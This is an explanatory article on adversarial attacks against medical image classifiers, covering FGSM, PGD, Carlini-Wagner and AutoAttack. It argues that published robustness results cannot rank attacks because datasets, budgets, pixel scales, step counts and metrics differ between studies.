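# Comparing adversarial attacks on a shared medical imaging database

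## What is an adversarial attack on a medical image?

An adversarial attack is a procedure that computes a small change to an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. On a medical image, the change is usually a faint pattern spread over the pixels of an X-ray, a scan, a skin photograph or a tissue slide. The altered image looks the same to a radiologist, but a model that labeled the original "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) now labels it "no finding". Computer-vision researchers described the effect in everyday photographs in 2013, and from 2018 on others tried the same procedures on medical images. Dozens of attacks now exist. An attack's strength relative to others depends on what it computes and how much it may change the image, so comparing attacks requires exact definitions of both.

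### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A neural network that classifies images is a function whose input x is a list of pixel values. A greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 50,176 numbers, which programmers usually scale to between 0 (black) and 1 (white). From these, the network computes one number per class, called a logit, and a final step called softmax converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. Users treat these as probabilities, and the class with the highest one is the model's answer.

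Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built three classifiers of this kind from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on ordinary photographs. The classifiers were for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, pneumothorax in chest X-rays and melanoma in magnified skin photographs. Their accuracy on unaltered test images was 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6%, respectively.

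The loss, J, measures how wrong a model's answer is. For classifiers it is normally the cross-entropy, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y for image x. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. During training, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights θ would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it.

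An attacker uses the same calculus but keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y). For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce all 50,176 rates, and the attacker then shifts the pixels to increase the loss.

### Threat models, norms and budgets

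A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows, what the attacker wants and what the attacker may change. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, build the limit on change into their definition: an adversarial example is an image x + δ that the model f classifies wrongly, f(x + δ) ≠ y, and that lies within a distance ε of the original. The number ε is the perturbation budget. What it permits depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of δ. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use:

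- ℓ0 is the number of values that changed.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.

The three norms can rank the same two changes differently. If an attacker brightens every pixel of the 224 by 224 image by 0.01, the ℓ∞ size is 0.01, the ℓ2 size is 2.24 and the ℓ0 size is 50,176. If the attacker instead turns a single black pixel white, all three sizes are 1. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the norms matches human vision perfectly. The pixel scale also matters, since a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0–1 scale.

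Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. *A Survey on Adversarial Deep Learning Robustness in Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2021) adds a grey-box attacker, who knows the model's structure but not its parameters. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and can learn from them by submitting many altered images. Another option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it and sends the resulting image to the real target. This can work because different networks often misread the same altered image.

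Experiments by Finlayson and colleagues suggest how much an attack's success depends on access to the model. With full access and a budget of ε = 0.02 in ℓ∞, their attack reduced the accuracy of all three classifiers to 0%. When they instead computed the altered images on a separately trained copy of the same architecture and tested them on the original classifiers, accuracy was 0.01% on retinas, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin. They called this second attack "black box", but in the vocabulary above it is a transfer attack by someone who knows the architecture.

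An attack can be targeted, meaning it must make the model output one particular wrong class, or untargeted, meaning any wrong class will do. The two are the same for a two-class question such as melanoma or no melanoma. With more classes, a targeted attack is harder, and its difficulty depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one chosen at random.

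Two figures usually summarize an attack's outcome. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share for which the attack causes an error within the budget, but papers differ on whether to count images that the model misclassified before the attack. In one run of the transfer attack, the skin classifier's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 37.9%. The success rate is 62.1% if every image misclassified under attack counts. If only images that the model first classified correctly count, it is 56.7% (49.7/87.6), assuming that the images misclassified at the start stayed misclassified.

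### The fast gradient sign method, with two pixels

The simplest standard attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The reasoning behind it starts from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If no pixel may change by more than ε, an attacker can shift the score most by changing every pixel by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn for n pixels with average absolute weight m. The limit per pixel stays the same in larger images, but the total shift grows with n. With 50,176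 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a limit of 0.01, the score shifts by about 5, which can take a two-class model from 90% sure of one answer to 94% sure of the other. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its ups and downs mostly cancel.

As an example, suppose a classifier for two-pixel images has weights (3, −4) and no bias. It labels an image "diseased" when the score is positive and "healthy" when it is negative. The image (0.5, 0.2) scores 3 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.7, so the classifier labels it "diseased", which we assume is correct. The decision boundary is the line where the score is zero.

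In ℓ∞, a budget of ε can lower the score by at most (3 + 4)ε = 7ε, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary is 0.7/7 = 0.10. FGSM finds this change by using the signs (−1, +1), because the loss rises when the first pixel gets darker and the second brighter. A step of 0.10 leads to (0.4, 0.3), where the score is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and any longer step changes the answer to "healthy". In ℓ2, the shortest path is perpendicular to the boundary, along the direction of the weights. The weight vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the distance is 0.7/5 = 0.14. If only one pixel may change, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is to raise the second from 0.2 to 0.375.

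| Change that reaches the boundary | New image | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ0 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM step of 0.10 | (0.400, 0.300) | 0.100 | 0.141 | 2 |
| Shortest ℓ2 route | (0.416, 0.312) | 0.112 | 0.140 | 2 |
| Second pixel only | (0.500, 0.375) | 0.175 | 0.175 | 1 |

Each row is the best in one norm and beaten in another, so "the smallest change" has no meaning until someone names the norm.

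For a linear two-class model, FGSM is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and an FGSM step of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks the method is an approximation, and they argued that it works because such networks behave almost linearly near any given image. Later measurements count against that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version usually lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The attack still causes errors, but with so much bending, a single long step is unlikely to be the best use of the perturbation budget.

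### Many short steps: BIM and PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the one long step with several short ones and recomputed the gradient after each. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where Clip pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value or has left the valid range. They moved each pixel by α = 1 grey level per step on the 0–255 scale and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which makes ten steps for a budget of 8. A targeted variant picks the class that the model considers least likely and steps so as to lower the loss for that class.

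Kurakin and colleagues tried the methods on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. FGSM halved the model's accuracy even at the smallest budget, but raising ε to 32 reduced it barely any further. BIM lowered accuracy more than FGSM did at budgets below 48. As Kurakin and colleagues note, none of these methods guarantees an error on any given image. Attacks called BIM can also use different settings. Apostolidis and Papakostas describe BIM as taking steps that add up to exactly ε, whereas ten steps of one grey level add up to more than a budget of 8 and rely on clipping to stay within it.

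Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the version that most later work uses. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began from the problem that an attacker would ideally solve: among all changes δ in an allowed set S, find the one with the highest loss L(θ, x + δ, y). PGD searches for it by

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

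where Π, the projection, returns the image to the nearest point of the allowed set around x. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection is the clipping of BIM. The difference in practice is the start. PGD sets out from a random point inside the budget, and the attacker can restart it from many such points and keep the worst result.

To test whether a search of this kind finds the worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. The researchers therefore conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, though they allowed that their search might have missed isolated points with higher loss.

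Their own results also show how much the measured accuracy depends on the attack's effort. They hardened one model by adversarial training (training on attacked images with their correct labels) and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. On handwritten digits, a hardened model scored 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and one start, and 89.3% against 100 steps and 20 starts. Accuracy under PGD is therefore hard to interpret without the number of steps and restarts. Together these set most of the query budget, which is the number of forward and backward passes the attack may use on one image.

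### The smallest change that works

FGSM, BIM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks. The user sets the budget ε, and the attack searches for the largest error within it. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest change that causes an error. On the two-pixel classifier, a fixed-budget attack with ε = 0.05 can lower the score only to 0.35 and fails, while one with ε = 0.12 reaches −0.14 and succeeds. An ideal minimum-norm attack returns 0.10, which explains both results, since the first budget is below this minimum and the second is above it.

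The best-known minimum-norm attack is that of Carlini and Wagner, or C&W for short. Stated directly, the task is to find the smallest δ for which the model answers with a chosen class t and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Optimisation software handles such a hard condition badly, so they replaced it with a penalty. The ℓ2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

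Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. The penalty f is positive while any other class has a higher logit than t, and it stops falling once t leads by κ, a margin the user sets to control how confident the errors are. The constant c sets the penalty's weight relative to the size of the change. If c is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the attack changes the image more than necessary, so the attack searches for the smallest c that works. To keep pixels in range, the attack rewrites each altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every w, and optimises over w.

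The other two norms need indirect methods. For ℓ0, the procedure runs the ℓ2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the attack fails on the remaining pixels. For ℓ∞, it penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth after each success.

All this takes far more computation than FGSM. When Carlini and Wagner compared seven possible penalties, they ran 20 rounds of search over c with 10,000 steps in each to make the search more precise. The worst penalty needed changes about three times as large as the best. On ImageNet, their untargeted ℓ2 attack needed an average change of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, an earlier attack. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear, computes the shortest step to the boundary much as in the two-pixel example, takes that step and repeats.

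Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks can be converted into each other. Carlini and Wagner turned FGSM and BIM into minimum-norm attacks by trying many budgets and keeping the smallest that worked. Conversely, the share of images whose smallest successful change is at most ε gives a minimum-norm attack's success rate at that budget.

### AutoAttack

Every attack so far has settings that a careless user can get wrong, and a badly set attack makes a model look safer than it is. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove the choice. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every model and data set:

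- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss, run without random restarts;
- targeted APGD-DLR, the same search with a loss built from differences between logits, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- targeted FAB, a minimum-norm attack, again aimed at nine classes;
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses no gradients, run once with 5,000 queries.

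An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This can matter a good deal, because two attacks with equal scores may succeed on different images. If one succeeds on images 1 to 40 out of a hundred and another on images 31 to 70, each leaves an accuracy of 60%, but together they leave 30%.

AutoAttack's standard form does not fit every medical task. Its targeted attacks try nine wrong classes, so the classifier needs at least ten classes in total, and its DLR loss uses the third-largest logit. A classifier that separates pneumothorax from no pneumothorax has only two logits, so running AutoAttack on it requires changing or dropping a component, and the result is no longer the standard test.

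### Who would attack a medical image

Finlayson and colleagues argued, and argued again in *Science* in 2019, that people in American health care would have financial reasons to do this. Doctors already choose billing codes that pay more than the case deserves, and insurers, who spend heavily to catch them, may well come to demand that an algorithm confirm a diagnosis before they pay. A dermatologist paid per procedure could then add noise to photographs of borderline moles so that the software always recommends surgery. An insurer obliged to cover eye surgery for every confirmed case of diabetic retinopathy could add noise to mildly positive images and pay for fewer operations. A company running a cancer drug trial could alter chest scans so that tumours appear to shrink. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the paper reports no actual cases, but the billing fraud they build on is well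 documented. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) names the same three areas: insurance, clinical decisions, and the approval of drugs and devices. *SoK* (2024), a review of security risks in medical AI, sorts attackers by position and adds cybercriminals, who get in through weaknesses in hospital image archives and old operating systems. It also notes that medical staff usually have only black-box access and that patients generally have none.

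Some features of medical imaging make attacks easier. Hospitals take images in standard positions under standard exposure, so an attack doesn't have to work across different angles and lighting, as it would on a road sign. Many medical classifiers start from the same few pretrained networks, which Finlayson and colleagues expected to help transfer attacks. Specialists often disagree about borderline images, so a wrong answer on one attracts little suspicion.

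### The proposal for a common database

In 2021 Apostolidis and Papakostas surveyed the work on medical images and found 103 papers. Their impression was that PGD usually does the most damage, but the studies they reviewed used data that had little in common. The survey lists thirteen frequently used data sets, the smallest with 247 chest X-rays and the largest with about 112,000. As future work, they proposed comparing all the attacks "on a common database" to find the strongest and to evaluate methods of defence and detection. Three years later Dong and colleagues still found no unified and fair way to measure defences.

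Dong and colleagues give two reasons for attacking a diagnostic model, to assess its robustness or to manipulate a medical outcome, and a ranking from such a comparison would be useful for both. A developer testing a model needs the attack that finds the most errors, even if it assumes unrealistic access to the model, because an attack can only set an upper limit on the model's robustness. A weak attack sets that limit too high. Defensive distillation, a retraining method, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then broke it on every image they tried.

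A hospital or regulator judging risk needs to know what a dishonest doctor, insurer or trial sponsor could actually do. If *SoK* is right about access, the doctor will rarely have the gradients that FGSM, PGD and C&W require, and so may be unable to run the attack that ranks highest in a white-box comparison.

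## Why do published results not show which attack is strongest?

In their survey, Apostolidis and Papakostas concluded from published studies that PGD usually does the most damage. They also call gradient-based attacks the most efficient group and say this is why researchers use them so often. They compared a table of general-purpose attacks with a table of attacks designed for medical images, and concluded that the medical ones are weaker. In both tables the rows come from different studies, each with its own images, models and settings. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, repeat the conclusion about gradient-based attacks and, from their own table of ten studies, also judge PGD the most effective. This adds little independent support, because five of those ten studies were already in the survey's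 table of existing attacks.

Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, later listed several of these results in a row, and the list shows the difficulty:

| Attack | Images | Model | Reported fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Mammograms | Custom network | up to 30% |
| FGSM | Lung CT scans | Custom network | 36% |
| FGSM | COVID-19 X-rays and CT scans | InceptionV3 | up to 63% |
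| FGSM | COVID-19 X-rays and CT scans | VGG-16 | up to 90% |
| One-pixel attack | Lung CT scans | Custom network | 2–3% |
| FGSM and PGD | Skin photographs | VGG-16, MobileNet | up to 75% |
| FGSM, PGD, C&W, BIM | X-rays, skin, retinas | ResNet-50 | up to 100% |

Reported figures for FGSM alone range from 30% to 90%, so a 40-point gap between FGSM in one paper and PGD in another is smaller than the gap between some papers that both used FGSM. Most of the figures are also maxima ("up to"), and an attack that many researchers have tried has had more chances to produce an extreme one. The list has only one direct comparison with separate figures, between FGSM and the one-pixel attack on lung scans. FGSM is a white-box attack that may alter every pixel, while the one-pixel attack is black-box and may alter only one.

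A published result depends on the attack and on at least eight other factors: the data set, the number of classes, the model's accuracy before the attack, its architecture, the perturbation budget and the pixel scale it is measured on, the number of steps, the attacker's goal, and the metric. When these other factors, which statisticians call confounders, vary along with the attack, nobody can tell whether the attack or one of them caused a difference in the results.

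In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to 2021 on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers and found that individual studies varied few of these factors. Each paper used only one data set, nine tested only one architecture, and nine asked a two-class question such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. Only five considered an attacker with less than full access to the model.

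The sixteen papers used different datasets and metrics. Five used the large X-ray collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), five used a COVID-19 set, four used a pneumonia set, and two used other data. Six reported only accuracy, while others reported success rates or, in one case, only the loss. Fourteen ran PGD or C&W, but Ghamizi and colleagues found that they used very few steps and small budgets, so the results may not allow a fair comparison of even those two attacks.

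### The data set

To find out how much the images matter, Ghamizi and colleagues attacked six models with the same architecture, DenseNet-121. Five were each trained on a different X-ray collection, and the sixth was trained on three of these combined. Each model scores 18 possible findings. They drew 5,120 images at random from each test set and ran white-box PGD with ε = 1/255 and 25 steps. The table gives top-1 robust accuracy, the percentage of attacked images for which the highest-scoring finding was still correct.

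| Model trained on | NIH images | CheXpert images | PadChest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.78 | 34.38 | 3.31 |
| CheXpert | 1.62 | 0.88 | 1.31 |
| PadChest | 8.25 | 11.78 | 12.06 |
| MIMIC | 8.16 | 5.72 | 17.47 |
| RSNA | 8.09 | 5.38 | 7.22 |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest | 4.78 | 5.56 | 8.62 |

The same attack, PGD, on the same architecture left accuracy anywhere from 0.88% to 34.38%. On NIH images, the NIH-trained model kept more than eight times the accuracy of the CheXpert-trained one. The same NIH-trained model ranked first on CheXpert images but second to last on PadChest images. Models did not reliably do better on images from the collection they were trained on, and the CheXpert-trained model had its worst result on CheXpert. Three teams that each tested on a different one of these collections would have reached different conclusions about how much damage PGD does and which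 model withstands it best.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the paper's tables contain no top-1 accuracy on clean images. The only other performance figure given with them is an average AUC above 0.79 for every model. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random image with the disease above a random image without it.) The CheXpert-trained model's 1.62% may mean that PGD ruined a good classifier, or that the classifier rarely ranked the right NIH finding first even before the attack.

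The paper's transfer tests give some reason to suspect that the models were inaccurate even before the attacks. When the researchers used one of the other five models to compute the altered images, the NIH-trained model scored between 15.66% and 15.81%, barely above its 13.78% under white-box attack. The CheXpert-trained model scored between 1.31% and 1.38%, slightly lower than under white-box attack. An attacker who has a model's own gradients should do clearly better than one who works from a different model, unless the model had little accuracy to lose. Almost perfect transfer would produce the same pattern, and telling the two explanations apart would require the models' scores on unaltered images.

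### Accuracy before the attack

A study that does report clean accuracy shows how much it changes the picture. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, trained networks of different depths on chest X-rays (pneumonia or normal), skin photographs (melanoma or not) and OCT scans, which are cross-sections of the retina (four classes). They attacked them with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD. For part of the study they hardened four of the networks by adversarial training. On the OCT scans, at ε = 4, the hardened networks gave these results:

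| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 78.12% | 47.28% | 30.84 | 39% |
| ResNet-20 | 71.01% | 62.56% | 8.45 | 12% |
| ResNet-32 | 62.77% | 57.06% | 5.71 | 9% |
| ResNet-50 | 88.67% | 67.95% | 20.72 | 23% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. PGD lowered accuracy least on ResNet-32, by fewer than six points, but ResNet-32 was the least accurate of the four classifiers before the attack, and ResNet-50 was still more accurate than ResNet-32 under attack. A survey that tabulates "fall in accuracy", as both surveys of the medical literature above did, would therefore make the same attack on the same images look weak against ResNet-32 and strong against ResNet-50.

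A similar case appears in the watermarking experiments of Apostolidis and Papakostas, who hid data in medical images, as hospitals do to protect patient records, and measured how far this misled three classifiers. On brain scans with four tumour classes, the two DenseNet models lost only about 5% of their accuracy, so they held up well by that measure. However, the researchers note that classifying these scans was the hardest of their three tasks and that the models did poorly on it even with clean images.

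### The number of classes

Suppose that a model is 95% accurate on a test set with equally common classes, and that an attack makes its predictions no better than random guesses. With two classes, its accuracy falls to 50%, a loss of 45 percentage points. With four classes it falls to 25%, a loss of 70 points, and with eleven it falls to about 9%, a loss of 86 points. The predictions are equally random in all three cases, but the loss with eleven classes is almost twice the loss with two.

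A skilled attack does better than this and can push accuracy to zero with any number of classes. The number of classes may still affect how hard that is, but the evidence is thin and researchers interpret it differently. Ghamizi and colleagues argue that two-class tests make models look too robust, because a model that recognises many findings at once has less distinct boundaries between them. They take this argument from earlier work and did not test it. They also discuss an experiment by Ma and colleagues on X-rays with two, three and four classes, in which PGD succeeded more than 99% of the time throughout, and they read it as a sign that vulnerability falls slightly as classes are added. Apostolidis and Papakostas, describing the same experiment, report that the attacks on three and four classes worked at a smaller budget than the one they give for two classes, which suggests the opposite.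 The experiment probably can't settle the question, because the success rates were all so close to 100%.

In the watermarking study, the two researchers expected CT scans to be the most robust of their three image types because the CT task had two classes, while the others had three and four. CT was the least robust, with accuracy falling by almost 50%. But the type of scan changed along with the number of classes, so this result does not refute the idea that having fewer classes improves robustness.

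### Architecture and training

The same data from Rodriguez and colleagues show how architecture alone could reverse a ranking of attacks. They tested five networks that had gone through ordinary training: the four ResNets and CBR-LargeT, a plain network with only five convolutional layers. All five were between 96% and 98% accurate on clean chest X-rays. At ε = 1 they scored as follows:

| Network | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
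|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 88.83% | 88.37% |
| ResNet-8 | 24.63% | 15.07% |
| ResNet-20 | 15.13% | 7.10% |
| ResNet-32 | 5.77% | 0.43% |
| ResNet-50 | 9.37% | 0.83% |

PGD does more damage than FGSM in every row, as expected. But if one team had published results for FGSM on ResNet-50 and another for PGD on CBR-LargeT, the first would have reported a fall of about 88 points and the second a fall of 8. A reader comparing the two papers would have concluded that FGSM is about ten times as strong as PGD.

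Adversarial training affects the results at least as much. In one paper's tests of PGD on chest X-rays, the ordinary ResNet-50 fell to 0.83% at ε = 1, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 still scored 61.11% at ε = 10. These results would seem to contradict each other in a table that left out the training method.

Architecture doesn't seem to have a constant effect that a reader could correct for. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the smallest of their ordinary networks was the most robust on all three kinds of image, and they recommend choosing the smallest model that performs adequately. Among their hardened networks, however, the order depended on the images. On chest X-rays, ResNet-8 kept the most accuracy (82.14%) and ResNet-50 the least, but on OCT scans those positions were reversed.

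Other studies also give conflicting results on which networks are more robust. MobileNetV2, which had the fewest parameters of the three models in the watermarking study, was the most vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduced lightweight networks to 0–7% accuracy on skin photographs, while ConvNeXt, a newer design, kept about 74%. In the survey, Apostolidis and Papakostas cite one study that found deeper classifiers more robust and another that found them more vulnerable. When Ghamizi and colleagues trained two architectures on the same combined X-ray data, DenseNet-121 did better than ResNet-50 on NIH images (4.78% against 3.31%) and CheXpert images (5.56% against 2.56%), but worse on PadChest images (8.62% against 11.44%).

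The same attack can have very different effects on one architecture, depending on how much of the network was trained. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) studied federated learning, in which several hospitals train a common model without sharing their images. Their model was CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, and one of their test sets was OrganMNIST, small CT slices that show eleven organs. In FedBN, one of the methods they compared for combining the hospitals' updates, each hospital keeps its own normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. PGD at its strongest setting reduced the FedBN model's accuracy on OrganMNIST to 0% when they trained only the final classification layer, but left it at 89.33% when they retrained the whole network.

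Fime and colleagues' results for FedAvg, which averages all the weights, again show why clean accuracy matters. They describe the fully retrained FedAvg model as performing poorly under attack, and it scored 5.12% under the weakest FGSM attack. But the attack's success rate was only 10.82%. Together, these figures imply that the model was at most about 16% accurate before the attack. Guessing among eleven equally common classes would give 9%, so FGSM had little accuracy to remove.

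### The budget and its unit

Results obtained with different perturbation budgets are not directly comparable. Ghamizi and colleagues take the accuracy left in their tests as evidence that earlier claims of 100% success for PGD on chest X-rays are "far from true". Both findings can be correct, because the tests differed. Finlayson and colleagues, whose paper is one of those behind the claims, used ε = 0.02. If that refers to pixels between 0 and 1, it equals about 5/255, five times the budget of Ghamizi and colleagues. Finlayson and colleagues also attacked a two-class model, where PGD only had to reverse one answer.

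Rodriguez and colleagues used different budgets for different images even within one study. For the ordinary networks, they report results at ε = 1 on chest X-rays, 0.1 on skin photographs and 2 on OCT scans. For each data set, they chose the value that gave the widest gap between the most and least robust networks. This is a reasonable way to show differences between networks, but it means that readers can't compare the three data sets and that the gaps in the table are the largest the researchers found.

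The paper also doesn't make clear what unit these budgets are in. The researchers scaled all images to values between 0 and 1 and tested budgets from 0.01 to 10. On that scale, an attacker with a budget of 1 could replace any image with any other, so no classifier would stay 88% accurate, as CBR-LargeT did, and a budget of 10 would be meaningless. For adversarial training the paper gives budgets of 3/255, 1/255 and 10/255, so the test budgets are probably in grey levels too, with ε = 10 meaning 10/255. If so, the skin attack at ε = 0.1 changed no pixel by more than a tenth of a grey level, which is less than an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, yet PGD still cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 95.20% to 43.63%. A reader who assumed the 0–1 scale would overestimate that budget by a factor of 255.

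Less obvious mistakes arise when software rescales the pixels again before they enter the network. Fime and colleagues set ε = 0.05 for their strong attacks. They also normalised the images by subtracting 0.5 from each pixel value and dividing the result by 0.5, which turns the range 0 to 1 into −1 to 1. How large a change ε = 0.05 allows in the original image depends on whether they applied the attack before or after this step.

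- If ε applies to pixels between 0 and 1, the attacker may change each by 0.05 × 255 = 12.75 grey levels.
- If ε applies after normalisation, the full range from black to white is 2 units wide, so 0.05 is only 2.5% of it, or about 6.4 grey levels.

The paper does not specify which scale it uses, and the measured sizes it reports for the changes fit either one. The largest change to any value is 0.05, as it must be, and the ℓ2 size on one data set is 19.398. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values, and changing each by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 size of 0.05 × √150,528 = 19.4 on either scale.

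A twofold difference in ε is enough to distort a comparison. When Fime and colleagues raised ε from 0.03 to 0.05 and also enlarged the steps, the accuracy of their FedAvg model under PGD on OrganMNIST fell from 64.38% to 49.07%. A second team that repeated the experiment but misinterpreted ε might well find a difference of similar size and attribute it to the attack or the model.

### The number of steps

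An iterative attack can use its budget only if its steps are long enough, or numerous enough, to get there. In Fime and colleagues' strong setting, BIM and PGD took ten steps of 0.003. BIM starts at the original image, so it could change no pixel by more than 0.03, although the budget allowed 0.05. In the medium setting, ten steps of 0.001 could cover a third of the budget of 0.03. PGD's random start puts some pixels near the edge of the permitted range at once, but a pixel that starts on the wrong side has too little travel to cross over. FGSM, with its single full step, loses nothing in this way. For the FedAvg model on OrganMNIST, with only the final layer trained and a clean accuracy of 90.12%, the results were:

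| Attack | Weak (ε = 0.01) | Medium (ε = 0.03) | Strong (ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66.34% | 56.25% | 53.69% |
| BIM | 74.19% | 62.82% | 48.68% |
| PGD | 77.01% | 64.38% | 49.07% |

FGSM, the simplest of the three attacks, was the strongest in the weak and medium settings and the weakest in the strong one. Short steps can't fully explain this, because ten steps covered 60% of the budget in both the weak and strong settings. The model also matters. Against FedBN on the same images, the weak version of PGD left 2.77% and the weak version of FGSM left 20.24%. Still, the weak and medium results are poor evidence that FGSM beats PGD, because PGD could not use a large part of its budget.

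Ghamizi and colleagues may have had the same problem. Top-1 robust accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as they raised the budget. A perfect attack could never produce this result, since every change that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one. The researchers suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. At their smallest budget, 0.5/255, the number of steps made little difference, and results levelled off at around 30% whether PGD took 5, 10, 25 or 50 steps. So a number of steps that is enough at a small budget can be too few at a larger one, in which case the measured accuracy overstates the model's robustness.

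### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues aimed both FGSM and PGD at the class to which the model gave the lowest probability. Chest X-rays and skin photographs had only two classes, so the attack was in effect untargeted. On the four-class OCT scans, it targeted one of three wrong classes, usually the most distant. They counted any error as a loss of accuracy, even though the attack was not aimed at the nearest wrong class. Part of the apparent robustness of the OCT models may therefore come from the choice of target.

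A published result can also understate what an attack could achieve. Ghamizi and colleagues compared their untargeted PGD with a version that steers the model towards findings that rarely occur together with the one it first predicted. The targeted version lowered the top-1 accuracy of the NIH-trained model on NIH images from 13.78% to 2.69%. In principle, an untargeted attack with the same budget should do at least as well, because any error the targeted attack causes would also count as a success for the untargeted one. The paper does not make explicit whether the budgets were equal. If they were, the untargeted PGD must have missed many errors it could have found, and the 13.78% reflects its poorly directed search as much as the model's robustness.

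### What the reported number counts

In the table that Ashraf and colleagues compiled, the "performance decline" column mixes several quantities. For some studies it gives the fall in accuracy, for others the accuracy that remained ("decreased to 7.41%"), and for others a "best attack performance". One PGD study on X-rays appears with three numbers for the same result: a lowest accuracy of 33.33%, a fall of 62.82 points and a success rate of 66.66%. These imply a clean accuracy of 96.15%, so a fourth measure would be the share of originally correct answers that the attack made wrong, which is 65.3%. Any of these four numbers, or none of them, might be the right one to compare with another study's "94.7%".

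The survey lists a fall of "50–100%" for Finlayson and colleagues, which probably combines two different measures. The upper end must be the share of correct answers lost, because none of their classifiers was perfect on clean images and so accuracy can't have dropped by 100 points. The lower end matches the 50-point fall in their transfer attack on skin photographs. The same column of the survey's table also includes segmentation studies, in which the model outlines an organ or a tumour and researchers measure how well the outline overlaps the true one. There is no obvious way to compare a 65% loss on outlines in brain scans with a number of wrong diagnoses.

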